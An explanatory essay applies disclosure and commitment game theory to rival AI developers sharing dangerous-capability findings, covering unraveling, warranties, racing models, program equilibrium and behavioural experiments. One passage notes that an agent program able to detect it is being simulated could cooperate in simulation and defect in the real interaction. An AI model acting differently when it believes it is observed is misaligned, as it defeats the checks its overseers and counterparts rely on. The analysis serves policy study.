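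Richarson adds that in later work by Verrecchia, more precise information led to more disclosure, because withholding it harmed the firm more. A better test could therefore make A more willing to share, as well as giving B better information.

For a developer, proof could mean handing over test prompts, describing how its staff got the best performance out of the model, or letting a rival see how advanced the model is. When A could only talk, a warning was believable only if it lowered A's payoff by between 2 and 7, with g at 3. Proof requires no minimum loss to be believable, because an A with a mild finding can't produce it.

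The maximum still applies. If A's loss from disclosing exceeds 7, A will stay silent, and B will assume that A either got a mild result or did not run the test.

Reading the evidence also takes B time. Milgrom considered a salesman whose buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one he was shown.

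Developer A could likewise show its rival B only the five most reassuring of its forty test results. Those five would be much stronger evidence if A had run six tests than if it had run forty, so B needs to know how many tests there were. Milgrom suggested modelling a salesman's ability to conceal information by making the number of facts random and unverifiable, but he did not pursue the idea.

### How a duty to report can discourage testing

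The calculations so far have taken e as given, but A decides whether to test. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed a seller who makes this choice and found that a law requiring sellers to disclose their test results can lead them not to test.

Suppose testing is free, B can't see whether A has tested, and A wants B to launch. If disclosure is voluntary, B can treat silence as bad news and wait. In that case, if A doesn't test, it has nothing to show, and B will wait. Testing gives A a 0.7 chance of a mild result that will persuade B to launch, so A tests, and B's expected payoff is 2.8.

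Now suppose that a law obliges A to share every result it has, and that A obeys. Silence can then mean only that A has not tested, so B has no reason to be suspicious of it. B's estimate stays at 0.3, and B launches. Testing would reduce the chance of a launch to 0.7, so A no longer has a reason to test. A stops testing, and B's expected payoff falls to 1.

This happens only because B would launch without any news. If the chance of a severe finding were 0.5 rather than 0.3, B would wait unless it saw a mild result, and A would test even under the duty. A duty to report is therefore most likely to backfire for dangers that rivals consider real but fairly unlikely.

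Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) examines the case where learning the facts costs money. A seller may then be silent because it decided that finding out was too expensive. For AI developers, this would apply most to tests that need scarce experts or a lot of computing power.

The game-theoretic model leaves out a developer's other reasons to test, such as protecting its own systems and customers. A real developer would probably not stop testing because of a reporting duty, but it could run fewer tests, put less effort into elicitation, or stop as soon as the AI model failed.

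A law that covers only findings permits all of this. Lawmakers could close some of these gaps by also requiring developers to run particular tests, with a set minimum level of effort, and to say which tests they ran.

### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

The silence calculation depends on A being able to prove a mild finding, which is usually harder with AI models than proving a severe one. If A's model breaks into a hardened system while B watches, B learns that the model can do at least that much. If the model fails, B learns only that it failed on that occasion, with those tools and instructions, because weak elicitation could have caused the failure even if the model was capable of the task.

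Capability tests therefore provide evidence for "at least" statements, like the labels on Grossman's apple boxes. Such statements are enough for unraveling when A wants its model to look dangerous. If A wants the model to look harmless, it needs to prove an "at most" statement, and a failed attempt at a task can't prove one.

B can still learn something from a test that finds nothing if it knows how thorough the test was. Suppose B thinks, perhaps because of its own early results, that there is a 0.6 chance that A's model has a severe ability. Let d be the chance that A's test would reveal the ability if the model has it. After a test that finds nothing, B's estimate falls to 0.6(1 − d)/(1 − 0.6d). If d is 0.5, the estimate is 0.43 and B still waits. If d is 0.8, it is 0.23 and B launches. B switches from waiting to launching when d is about 0.56.

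But A chooses how thorough the test is. If A wants B to launch, A would like to keep d low while B believes it is high. The score alone does not reveal d, so B would need detailed records of the elicitation work. Even those might not show which methods A knew about but decided not to try.

Proof therefore protects B much better against exaggeration than against understatement. If A has only a mild finding, it can't demonstrate a severe ability, provided B can rule out secret help from human experts. Technical certificates might help B do that. But if A is hiding a severe finding, it can look just like a developer that found nothing or never tested.

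Grossman proposed guaranteeing the outcome as another way to make a reassuring claim credible when nobody can check it in advance. For example, a client can't easily judge a lawyer's skill, but the lawyer can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and only $1,000 for a loss. In Grossman's model, a full warranty leaves the customer equally well off whether or not the product fails. Customers conclude that a seller who offers less has a worse product than he wants them to think.

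In the worked example, a full warranty from A would pay B 10 in the severe case, turning B's loss of 6 into a gain of 4. B would then get 4 whether or not the finding was severe, so it would not need to know what A had found. If A knew its finding was severe, it would expect to pay the 10, so it would offer the warranty only if B's launch was worth more than 10 to A.

Warranties, however, are better suited to ordinary product failures than to dangerous-capability findings. Grossman assumes that the customer can't affect the chance of failure, but B could launch carelessly once A had promised to cover B's losses. A large cyberattack or a biological weapon could also do more damage than A could pay for, and most of the victims might be outsiders with no claim under the warranty.

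### What true news does to a race

So far, knowing more has always made B better off, but in a race, true information can put everyone in more danger. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

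"Racing to the Precipice" compares three situations: teams know nobody's ability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. In its model, the danger tends to increase as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Ability is spread evenly from 0 to a maximum of either 1 or 2. A team can gain at most 1 by giving up all its safety, so ability matters more relative to risk-taking when the maximum is higher.

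| What the teams know | Maximum ability of 1 | Maximum ability of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Only their own | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Both teams' | 0.67 | 0.42 |

If both teams' abilities are public, the weaker team can threaten to win by giving up its own safety, so the leader has to keep its safety no higher than the gap between their abilities. Two equally able teams therefore give up all safety. If a team knows only its own ability, its equilibrium safety level is half that ability.

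A team with an ability of 0.9 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.45. If the two teams then learn each other's ability, the team's safety level falls to 0.1 when the rival is at 0.8 and rises to 0.7 when the rival is at 0.2. Openness therefore reduces the danger when it reveals a large gap and increases it when it reveals a close race. Telling a rival that you have just reached the ability it is about to reach is the more dangerous kind of disclosure, because it reveals a close race.

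The results also depend on how much the teams mind losing. If a rival's safe victory is half as bad as a disaster, and the maximum ability is 1, the chance of disaster is 0.56 when each team knows only its own ability and 0.42 when both abilities are public. (This assumes that the weaker team never threatens to win on terms it would regret.) The danger is still lowest when neither team knows any abilities, including its own, because both then choose full safety. But developers that test their models already know much about their own abilities, so the comparison between private and public information is more relevant to them.

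In this model, the teams already know how the risk depends on safety, so they learn only about ability. B learns from a dangerous-capability finding both that a capability is dangerous and that A already has it. B then has a reason to wait because of the danger, but may also have a reason to hurry because of A's progress.

The worked example can include both effects. Suppose B learns that A is ahead and therefore expects to lose w in market position if it waits. B now waits only if the chance of a severe ability is at least (4 + w)/10. If w is 2, the cut-off rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If B put the chance at 0.5, it would have waited before hearing that A was ahead but would now launch, unless the same message also made it more worried about the danger.

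Conclusive proof of a severe ability would still make B wait if w was 6 or less. A vague warning could do more harm than either silence or proof, because it might show B that A was ahead without convincing it of the danger. A could reduce w by holding back its own model, which is one reason to tie disclosure to commitments on both sides.

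## Disclosure on condition that the other side discloses

Evidence that proves one fact can also reveal others. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries close to war over a piece of territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could confirm its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and country 1 could then attack it there. So a strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out, country 1 makes an offer that only a weak country would accept, and war follows.

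Suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from war and a weak one expects 0.2, so those are the lowest offers they would accept. If country 1 thinks there is a 0.6 chance that country 2 is strong, it averages 0.44 by offering 0.2 and gets 0.4 by offering 0.6. It therefore offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 fights. If a strong country 2 let in the inspectors, country 1 would offer 0.6, which is no better for country 2 than war. If an attack on the weak point then reduced country 2's payoff by 0.2, country 2 would end up with 0.4.

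DiGiovanni and Clifton's earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), gives the general condition. Country 1 makes the low offer if the chance that country 2 is strong is below (p<sub>S</sub> − p<sub>W</sub>)/(p<sub>S</sub> − p<sub>W</sub> + c₁ + c₂), where p<sub>S</sub> and p<sub>W</sub> are the chances that a strong and a weak country 2 would win, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war. With the numbers above, the cut-off is two-thirds. If country 2 had no weak point, a strong country 2 would let the inspectors in, so country 1 would infer from a refusal that country 2 was weak, which is the unraveling result.

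Country 2 can avoid the war by waiting to admit inspectors until country 1 has bound itself to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and not to attack the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and a weak one gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. Country 1 also gains from binding itself, averaging 0.46 instead of 0.44.

### Commitments that depend on commitments

Conditional promises can easily become circular. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper's solution is to make each player's commitment depend on the other player's commitment, not on what the other player does. Each advertisement must therefore determine a price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

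Kalai and colleagues call a conditional commitment a device. In one example, a divorcing couple is in a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never the worse choice, so both spouses can hire one and reach a cooperative settlement, even though they play only once. Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game with finitely many strategies, devices can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, with both players free to decline to commit.

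Those players have no private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) adds private information, but its players cannot prove what they know. An agreement between them must therefore be incentive compatible, meaning that no player gains by misreporting their private information. The peaceful split above fails this requirement because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.7.

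In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, players can prove what they know to each other. Each player learns its private information, and then all players submit devices at the same time. A player's device determines its action and which other players it discloses its information to. Both decisions can depend on the other players' devices.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem holds for any number of players, but the notation is simpler for two. Let t₁ and t₂ be what players 1 and 2 privately know, which game theorists call their types. An agreement μ sets out what both players do for each pair of types, possibly using a shared random signal. Player 1's payoff is u₁, and x₁(t₁) is the payoff it expects when it knows t₁ but not t₂. The following conditions are written for player 1, and the same ones apply to player 2:

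- **Feasible:** some agreement μ produces the payoffs, so that x₁(t₁) = E[u₁(t₁, t₂, μ(t₁, t₂)) | t₁].
- **Interim individually rational:** player 2 has a punishment τ₂(t₂) such that, for every t₁, x₁(t₁) ≥ max over a₁ of E[u₁(t₁, t₂, a₁, τ₂(t₂)) | t₁]. Here a₁ is any action player 1 might take in response.
- **Incentive compatible:** for every t₁ and every false report s₁, x₁(t₁) ≥ E[u₁(t₁, t₂, μ(s₁, t₂)) | t₁].

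Forges proved that the equilibrium payoffs in her setting are exactly those that meet all three conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that conditional disclosure makes the third unnecessary:

Equilibrium payoffs = {x : x is feasible and interim individually rational}

In the proof that every such payoff can be an equilibrium, all players submit an agreed device. If everyone else has submitted it too, the device discloses its owner's type and carries out the owner's part of μ. Since players can only disclose the truth, an agreement holds even if someone would prefer to lie. If a player submits anything else, the other devices disclose nothing to that player and carry out the punishment. With more than two players, the punishers still share their types with each other to coordinate.

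A deviating player can then expect at most the right-hand side of the second condition, which is no more than it would have got by complying. This assumes that the deviator doesn't know the other players' types. If they disclosed their types before punishing it, the deviator could choose a better response, just as country 1 would attack the weak point if it knew the location. The punishers don't need to know the deviator's type because the same punishment works against every type.

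The theorem shows which outcomes can be equilibria but does not predict which one the players will reach. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that when players submit computer programs, the equilibria of the ordinary game remain available. Each player can submit a program that ignores the other and takes the same action as in the ordinary equilibrium. By the same reasoning, countries with conditional devices could still end up staying silent and going to war.

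### Devices written as computer programs

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines it as a situation in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs' source code and chooses an action, and no player could do better by changing only its own program. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another. However, this program would also defect against one that behaved identically but had different code.

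Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version relies on the other program's behaviour instead. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. The occasional unconditional choice stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this program to private information. Their program simulates the others to check whether they disclose their types and carry out the agreement, and it punishes them if they don't. It discloses its own type to programs that disclose in return and either carry out the agreement or help to punish a deviator. A shared random signal makes all copies cooperate unconditionally at the same moments. The signal doesn't reveal how deep in the chain of simulations a program is, because a program that could detect it was being simulated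 could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real interaction.

A cheat will sometimes benefit from this unconditional cooperation. Its expected gain is at most u × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. This limit is about 2% of u when ε is 0.01 and 23% when ε is 0.1. A smaller ε makes cheating less profitable but lengthens the simulations. The chain is certain to stop only when the random draws at two successive levels are both below ε, which takes about 10,000 levels on average when ε is 0.01.

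Players must also show that the code they shared controls their behaviour, and that code may reveal their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for strategy from the code for private information. Alternatively, AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only the devices' outputs. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything that another agent's device had withheld.

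### What this would mean for two developers

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote about AI agents, and this section extends their model to the companies that train those agents. Developer A takes the place of country 2. Its dangerous-capability finding corresponds to military strength, and the way its AI model gained the capability corresponds to the weak point.

To prove the capability, A might have to show B tools, prompts or training data that reveal how the model gained it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent research has shown that filtering training data can prevent a model from developing dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge about biological threats. Details of the data could therefore help a rival avoid a capability or reproduce it. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention a similar case from economics, in which a firm stays silent to protect a secret technology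 and so also withholds other useful information.

Return to the worked example with g at 3, and suppose A can prove a severe finding only by showing a method that B could copy. Copying would cost A another 8. If the finding is severe, the payoffs are:

| What A and B do | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent and B launches | −5 | −6 |
| A shows proof, and B waits but copies the method | −6 | 0 plus the value of the method |
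| A shows proof after B has bound itself to wait and not to copy | 2 | 0 |

A would rather stay silent unless B makes this commitment. If B does, both developers do as well on average as if B could see A's result without learning the method. This outcome is feasible and interim individually rational, meaning that each developer, given what it already knows, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. It isn't incentive compatible, because A would like to claim a severe finding when it has a mild one. B therefore needs proof of the finding's severity as well as a contract.

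Conditional disclosure might also reduce wasteful spending in a race. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider two firms that bid for a prize and must both pay their bids, just as rival developers both pay for training regardless of who wins. Each firm values the prize between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, each bids half the square of that value, and each averages a payoff of about 0.17. If they disclose conditionally, the firm with the lower value can bid nothing and the other can bid a token amount, which raises the average payoff to nearly 0.33. Unverified claims would not achieve this, because the firm with the lower value would exaggerate how much it values the prize.

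### Where the fit is poor

The theorem assumes that players can prove their exact type. A can often prove a severe ability, which is all the table requires, but it cannot prove a mild finding. A may not know its own type if its elicitation was weak.

The theorem also assumes that commitments are visible and binding. B's promise to wait nearly meets this assumption, because A would notice a public launch. B's promise not to use A's method, which is what makes disclosure safe for A, is harder to enforce because B's staff can't unlearn the method and A can't see whether they used it in the next training run.

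DiGiovanni and Clifton call their result an upper bound on how well such agents could cooperate. They say neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. They add that even AI agents with both might not understand each other's commitments if their developers had not coordinated.

A weaker requirement may be enough if A can separate the finding from the method. In the war example, DiGiovanni and Clifton show that country 2 needs no conditions if inspectors can measure its strength without discovering its weak point. Some proposals for AI disclosure attempt a similar separation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests publishing normalised or high-level summaries of computing power so that developers don't reveal how they allocate it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI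 Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing broad insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Summaries protect A's method better but give B less to check.

### Contracts, escrow and exchange

Kalai and colleagues point out that an ordinary contract is already a conditional commitment, since each party agrees to honour it on condition that the other does. A and B could sign a contract that obliges B to postpone its launch if A proves a severe finding. If B launched in breach of it, the breach would be easy to prove.

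A clause against copying is weaker. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on information sharing between AI agents, notes that non-disclosure agreements require costly monitoring and litigation after the event. If copying is worth 3 to B and A would detect it one time in five, the penalty must be at least 15 to deter B. A court might also take longer to decide the case than A's lead would have lasted.

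B has to sign the contract before it sees A's evidence. Forges (2016), in *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, studied contracts that players can still reject after exchanging information. If B had that option, it could read the evidence, refuse to sign, and use what it had learned. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified the same problem in markets for information, where buyers want to see the information before paying for it but already have it once they have seen it.

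*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler procedure. Each player announces what it plans to do, and everyone then accepts or rejects the combined plan, which binds them only if they all accept. Players don't have to reveal their source code or their full strategy, a requirement that Zhu and colleagues consider a practical problem with earlier conditional commitments. A could propose to show its proof, and B could propose to wait and not to copy. The procedure still assumes that something enforces an accepted plan, and a voluntary agreement like the Frontier Model Forum's does not provide that enforcement.

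Escrow could solve the problem of who goes first. A would deposit its evidence with a third party, which would release it only after B had signed. B could still misuse the method later. A third party with enough expertise could examine the evidence itself and tell B only whether the finding was severe. B would then have to trust the third party's judgement, and A would have to trust it to keep the method secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton designed their devices for situations where no such party exists.

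If both developers have findings, they could exchange them at the same moment, so that neither could take the other's information and withhold its own. But *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) notes that no protocol can guarantee a completely fair exchange without a trusted third party or some further assumption.

Exchanging information in small steps limits how much either side can lose. In the model in *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010), disclosing information leaves a player worse off, and players disclose later information only to make up for each other's earlier losses. Once one side has nothing left to disclose, the other has no reason to reciprocate, so the exchange has to be gradual and open-ended. This arrangement suits routine sharing of test results better than a single alarming finding just before a release.

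Long relationships can partly replace enforcement. In *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), firms can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough and tell each other what they have observed, even though each has only an imperfect private view of whether the others are disclosing. But for a class of games that includes contributions to a public good, *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* shows that binding commitment can achieve every equilibrium payoff of infinitely repeated play, as well as some that repeated play cannot.

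### Scoring one report against another

When nobody can check a report directly, payment for it can depend on how it compares with someone else's, an approach called peer prediction. Kong and colleagues give the example of a medical company that buys opinions on difficult images from two hospitals. Nobody knows the right answers, but the hospitals' honest opinions should be related because both hospitals are looking at the same images.

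For yes-or-no answers, the score is the rate at which the sellers agree on the same question minus the rate at which their answers to different questions match:

Score = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = bᵢ] − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ 1[aᵢ = bⱼ]

Here N is the number of questions, aᵢ and bᵢ are A's and B's answers to question i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Suppose A and B run the same four tests for dangerous abilities, and both find yes, yes, no and no. If B reports honestly, A's score depends on what A reports, as follows.

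| A's report | Matches on the same test | Matches on different tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Yes to all four | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the full protocol, the buyer and sellers place deposits in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The buyer sends each seller the questions in a different random order. The sellers encrypt their answers and commit to them, then jointly calculate the score using a cryptographic method that reveals only the result. Finally, they release the keys, and the buyer either pays or challenges the answers. A seller caught breaking the protocol loses its deposit, and so does a buyer who makes a false challenge.

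The comparison with the two hospitals fits poorly when two developers test their own models, because different models can produce different results even if both developers report honestly. Even if similar training tends to produce similar abilities, OpenAI's perplexity figures don't show how often a rival would get the same test results.

Suppose each model shows a dangerous ability on half of the tests. If the two models' results agree 90% of the time, honest answers earn an average score of 0.4, while always answering "yes" earns 0. If a false alarm is worth 2 to A, the buyer must pay at least 5 per point of score to outweigh it. If the results agree only 55% of the time, honest answers earn an average of 0.05, and the buyer must pay at least 40 per point.

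Rare dangers cause a worse problem, because a report that gives the same answer to every question always scores zero. If A finds nothing on any test, it gets the same score for saying so as for raising a false alarm on all of them, so the payment does not discourage the lie.

The method also requires all the questions to have the same prior odds, which is unlikely for a mixture of biological and cyber tests. Kong and colleagues assume that the sellers don't initially know each other's identity, since otherwise they could agree on a pattern of answers, but the leading AI developers know who their rivals are. Only the buyer sees the answers, so unless the buyer passed on A's finding, B would learn only what it could infer from the payment.

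Findings on two developers' separate models are therefore probably too loosely related for this method to support a warning about a single dangerous ability. It would work better if two teams independently ran many similar tests on the same model, because a difference between their reports would then be stronger evidence about the testers.

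## Experiments on whether people disclose and how they read silence

The models so far assume that both developers work out what a message or a silence implies and then act in their own best interest. Economists have tested this by putting people in similar positions and paying them small amounts of money. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, used a game close to the worked example.

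A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly. The sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's colour. A red ball represents a severe finding and a guess of red represents waiting, so the sender is like a developer, A, that always wants B to wait. Without any information about the draw, the receiver should guess blue.

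The sender first announced a plan for when to send "red", "blue" or a blank message. The sender then saw the ball and could secretly change the plan, but the computer might follow the announced plan anyway. Both players knew the chance of this, which was 20%, 80% or 100% depending on the version. In half of the versions, messages could be blank but could not name the wrong colour. The players were 384 New York University undergraduates. Each played one version for 25 rounds, with a randomly drawn partner each round, and the analysis covers the last ten.

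When the plan rarely binds, theory predicts that uncheckable messages carry no information and that checkable ones reveal everything. When the plan always binds and messages are uncheckable, the sender's best plan is to say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. Half of those "red" messages are true, which is just enough for the receiver to guess red. With checkable messages, the sender can get the same result by sending a blank in those cases. Theory therefore predicts that when the plan always binds, it makes no difference whether messages can be checked.

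The table shows how much information senders gave, measured by how closely an ideal receiver's guesses would track the ball's colour, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Chance that the plan binds | Checkable: predicted | Checkable: observed | Uncheckable: predicted | Uncheckable: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

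The results at 20% support both the cheap-talk and unraveling predictions. The results at 100% contradict the prediction that checking stops mattering, because senders gave much more information when they could not lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who ignored the advantage of a binding plan. In the uncheckable version at 80%, about 30% of the strategies amounted to announcing "red" for every ball, which gave receivers no reason to listen.

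A developer could similarly agree to a binding rule, before testing its model, for reporting whatever it finds. The experiment suggests that some people would overlook the benefit of doing so, and that requiring evidence would work better than relying on them to design a good rule.

Senders also abandoned their plans when they could. In the same version, their announced plans scored 0.43 for information, but the choices they made after seeing the ball scored 0.02. Receivers gave little weight to plans that senders could quietly drop, as theory says they should. When the plan always bound the sender, a message that the plan made convincing raised the share of red guesses by 40 percentage points compared with an unconvincing one. When the plan bound the sender only 20% of the time, the difference was 6 points.

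### More truth than theory predicts

Players in other cheap-talk experiments have been more honest than this. Cai and Wang tested Crawford and Sobel's model of partly shared interests in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; published in a journal in 2006). Their players were mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the three main sessions had 92 places in total.

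The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the true one. The sender earned most when the receiver's choice was higher than the true number by a known amount, d. No two people played each other more than once. The following table gives the theoretically predicted correlations first and the observed ones second.

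| d | True number and message | Message and receiver's choice | True number and receiver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

As Crawford and Sobel predicted, people communicated less as their interests moved apart. But at a d of 4, where theory predicts no communication, senders still revealed some of the truth and receivers still relied on it. Economists call this overcommunication. For example, a message of "5" came with a true number of 3.25 on average, so it was exaggerated but still informative.

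Receivers did not benefit from the extra honesty because they trusted the messages too much. When d was 4, they earned an average of 65.8 points per round, but could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9 points, more than the predicted 29.5. A developer that hears an exaggerated warning from a rival could make the same mistake, correctly recognizing that the warning is partly true but not discounting it enough.

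Cai and Wang found no clear sign that players learned to play better, even over 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese players. Minozzi and Woon (2025) write in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* that 25 years of experiments support the prediction that communication declines as interests diverge, but offer little or no support for the exact behaviour that theory predicts.

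Fréchette and colleagues' score of zero at 20% is less of an exception than it looks, because the uncheckable messages did contain a little truth. A receiver who read them correctly would have put the chance of a red ball at 0.41 on average when it was red, and at 0.30 when it was blue. That difference was too small to change the receiver's guess, because changing it required a chance of at least 0.5. Cai and Wang's receivers could respond to small differences because they had nine options. A developer that can only wait or launch is more like Fréchette and colleagues' receivers, so a little extra honesty from a rival would matter only if the developer was already close to changing its decision.

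Whether companies would also overcommunicate depends partly on why people do. Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish explanations based on preferences, such as a dislike of lying, from those based on limited strategic thinking. In the second kind, some people tell the truth or believe what they hear, others reason one step further and exploit them, and others reason further still. Cai and Wang classified about 75% of their players as types of this sort, including senders who always told the truth and receivers who always believed it. A model in which players reason correctly about each other but make random mistakes also fit the data fairly well, so the experiment does not settle the cause.

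Competition between senders may reduce this honesty. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with private information about their own preferences sent messages to the same receiver. Both consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. This setup is closer to the AI industry than one with a single sender whose motives are known, because a developer may hear from several rivals without knowing how much each would gain if it delayed its release.

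### Too much trust in silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, studied a simple game in which a sender could prove what they knew or stay silent, and a receiver had to interpret any silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and they withheld information accordingly.

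This contradicts the prediction of full unraveling, which requires receivers to assume the worst. It also shows why receivers' errors lead senders to disclose less. Suppose A wants its model to look harmless and can prove the model's danger grade, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, with 4 the most dangerous. If B reasoned correctly, it would treat silence as a 4. If B treats silence as a 2.8, A will prove a 1 or a 2 but hide a 3 or a 4. The average grade behind A's silence is then 3.5, so B underestimates the danger of the most dangerous models.

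B can avoid most of this without being perfectly suspicious. If it treated silence as a 3.2, an A with a 3 would prove it, and only an A with a 4 would have a reason to stay silent. B would still underestimate the 4.

The full feedback that players received after every round may explain why unraveling was nearly complete in Fréchette and colleagues' game. Developers, by contrast, release major models a few times a year and may never learn why a rival stayed silent about a test. B will therefore learn little from repeated dealings about what A's silence means unless somebody later reveals what A had found.

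### Incomplete labels on AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use incomplete information about AI systems, with 330 participants recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned about $0.10 for a correct answer.

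Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw a label giving each system's accuracy in testing. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, because the test had not revealed their poor training data. Another group of 30 people, with nine bad systems, also saw data-quality labels, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

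The second column below follows from the design. The third shows how much the accuracy label changed the number of correct answers in each set of ten decisions, converted from participants' earnings.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Extra correct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

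The label did not change how often people delegated, but it reduced how often they chose bad systems. This supports the prediction that people can use a true but incomplete disclosure. The label became much less useful when most systems were bad, because a high score then usually belonged to a bad system. A person who relied on such a score would have been correct about a third of the time, compared with the 55% that Erlei and colleagues expected of people working alone.

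To read an incomplete label correctly, people need to know how common bad systems are. Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, and their estimates hardly improved over the 30 decisions. B would have a similar problem with a rival's reassuring test score, because it would have to estimate how often such scores come from weak elicitation.

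The group that could identify the good system answered about three more questions in ten correctly than people who saw no labels. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to AI, even though the good system was much more accurate than most people. They earned about a fifth less than they would have if they had always delegated to it. This contradicts the prediction that fully informed people make the most profitable choice. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, and lingering distrust of AI may explain this. Seeing A's result would likewise help B only if B changed its plans when it should.

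These results concern only the listener's side. The experimenters decided what to disclose, and no human sellers chose what to reveal or hide.

### Refusing free information

A developer might also prefer not to hear a rival's finding. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, showed pairs of participants two possible games and asked each person whether they wanted to learn, for free, which one they would play. Each player was told the other's choice before the game began. In one version both games involved common interests, in another both involved conflicting interests, and in a third there was one of each.

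*Strategic commitment to forgo information* reports that participants' tendency to refuse information matched what rational players would do. Participants understood that knowing more could leave them worse off, because the other player might cooperate more with someone who had chosen not to know. This supports the game-theoretic claim that information can have negative value when other people respond to your having it.

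B might similarly refuse to learn how close A was to a powerful ability, so that A would have less reason to fear that B would speed up in response. This would work only if A knew that B had refused and believed that B had no other way to find out. B would also miss any warning about the danger. A message that described the danger without revealing A's progress would give B less reason to refuse, though it might be hard to write.

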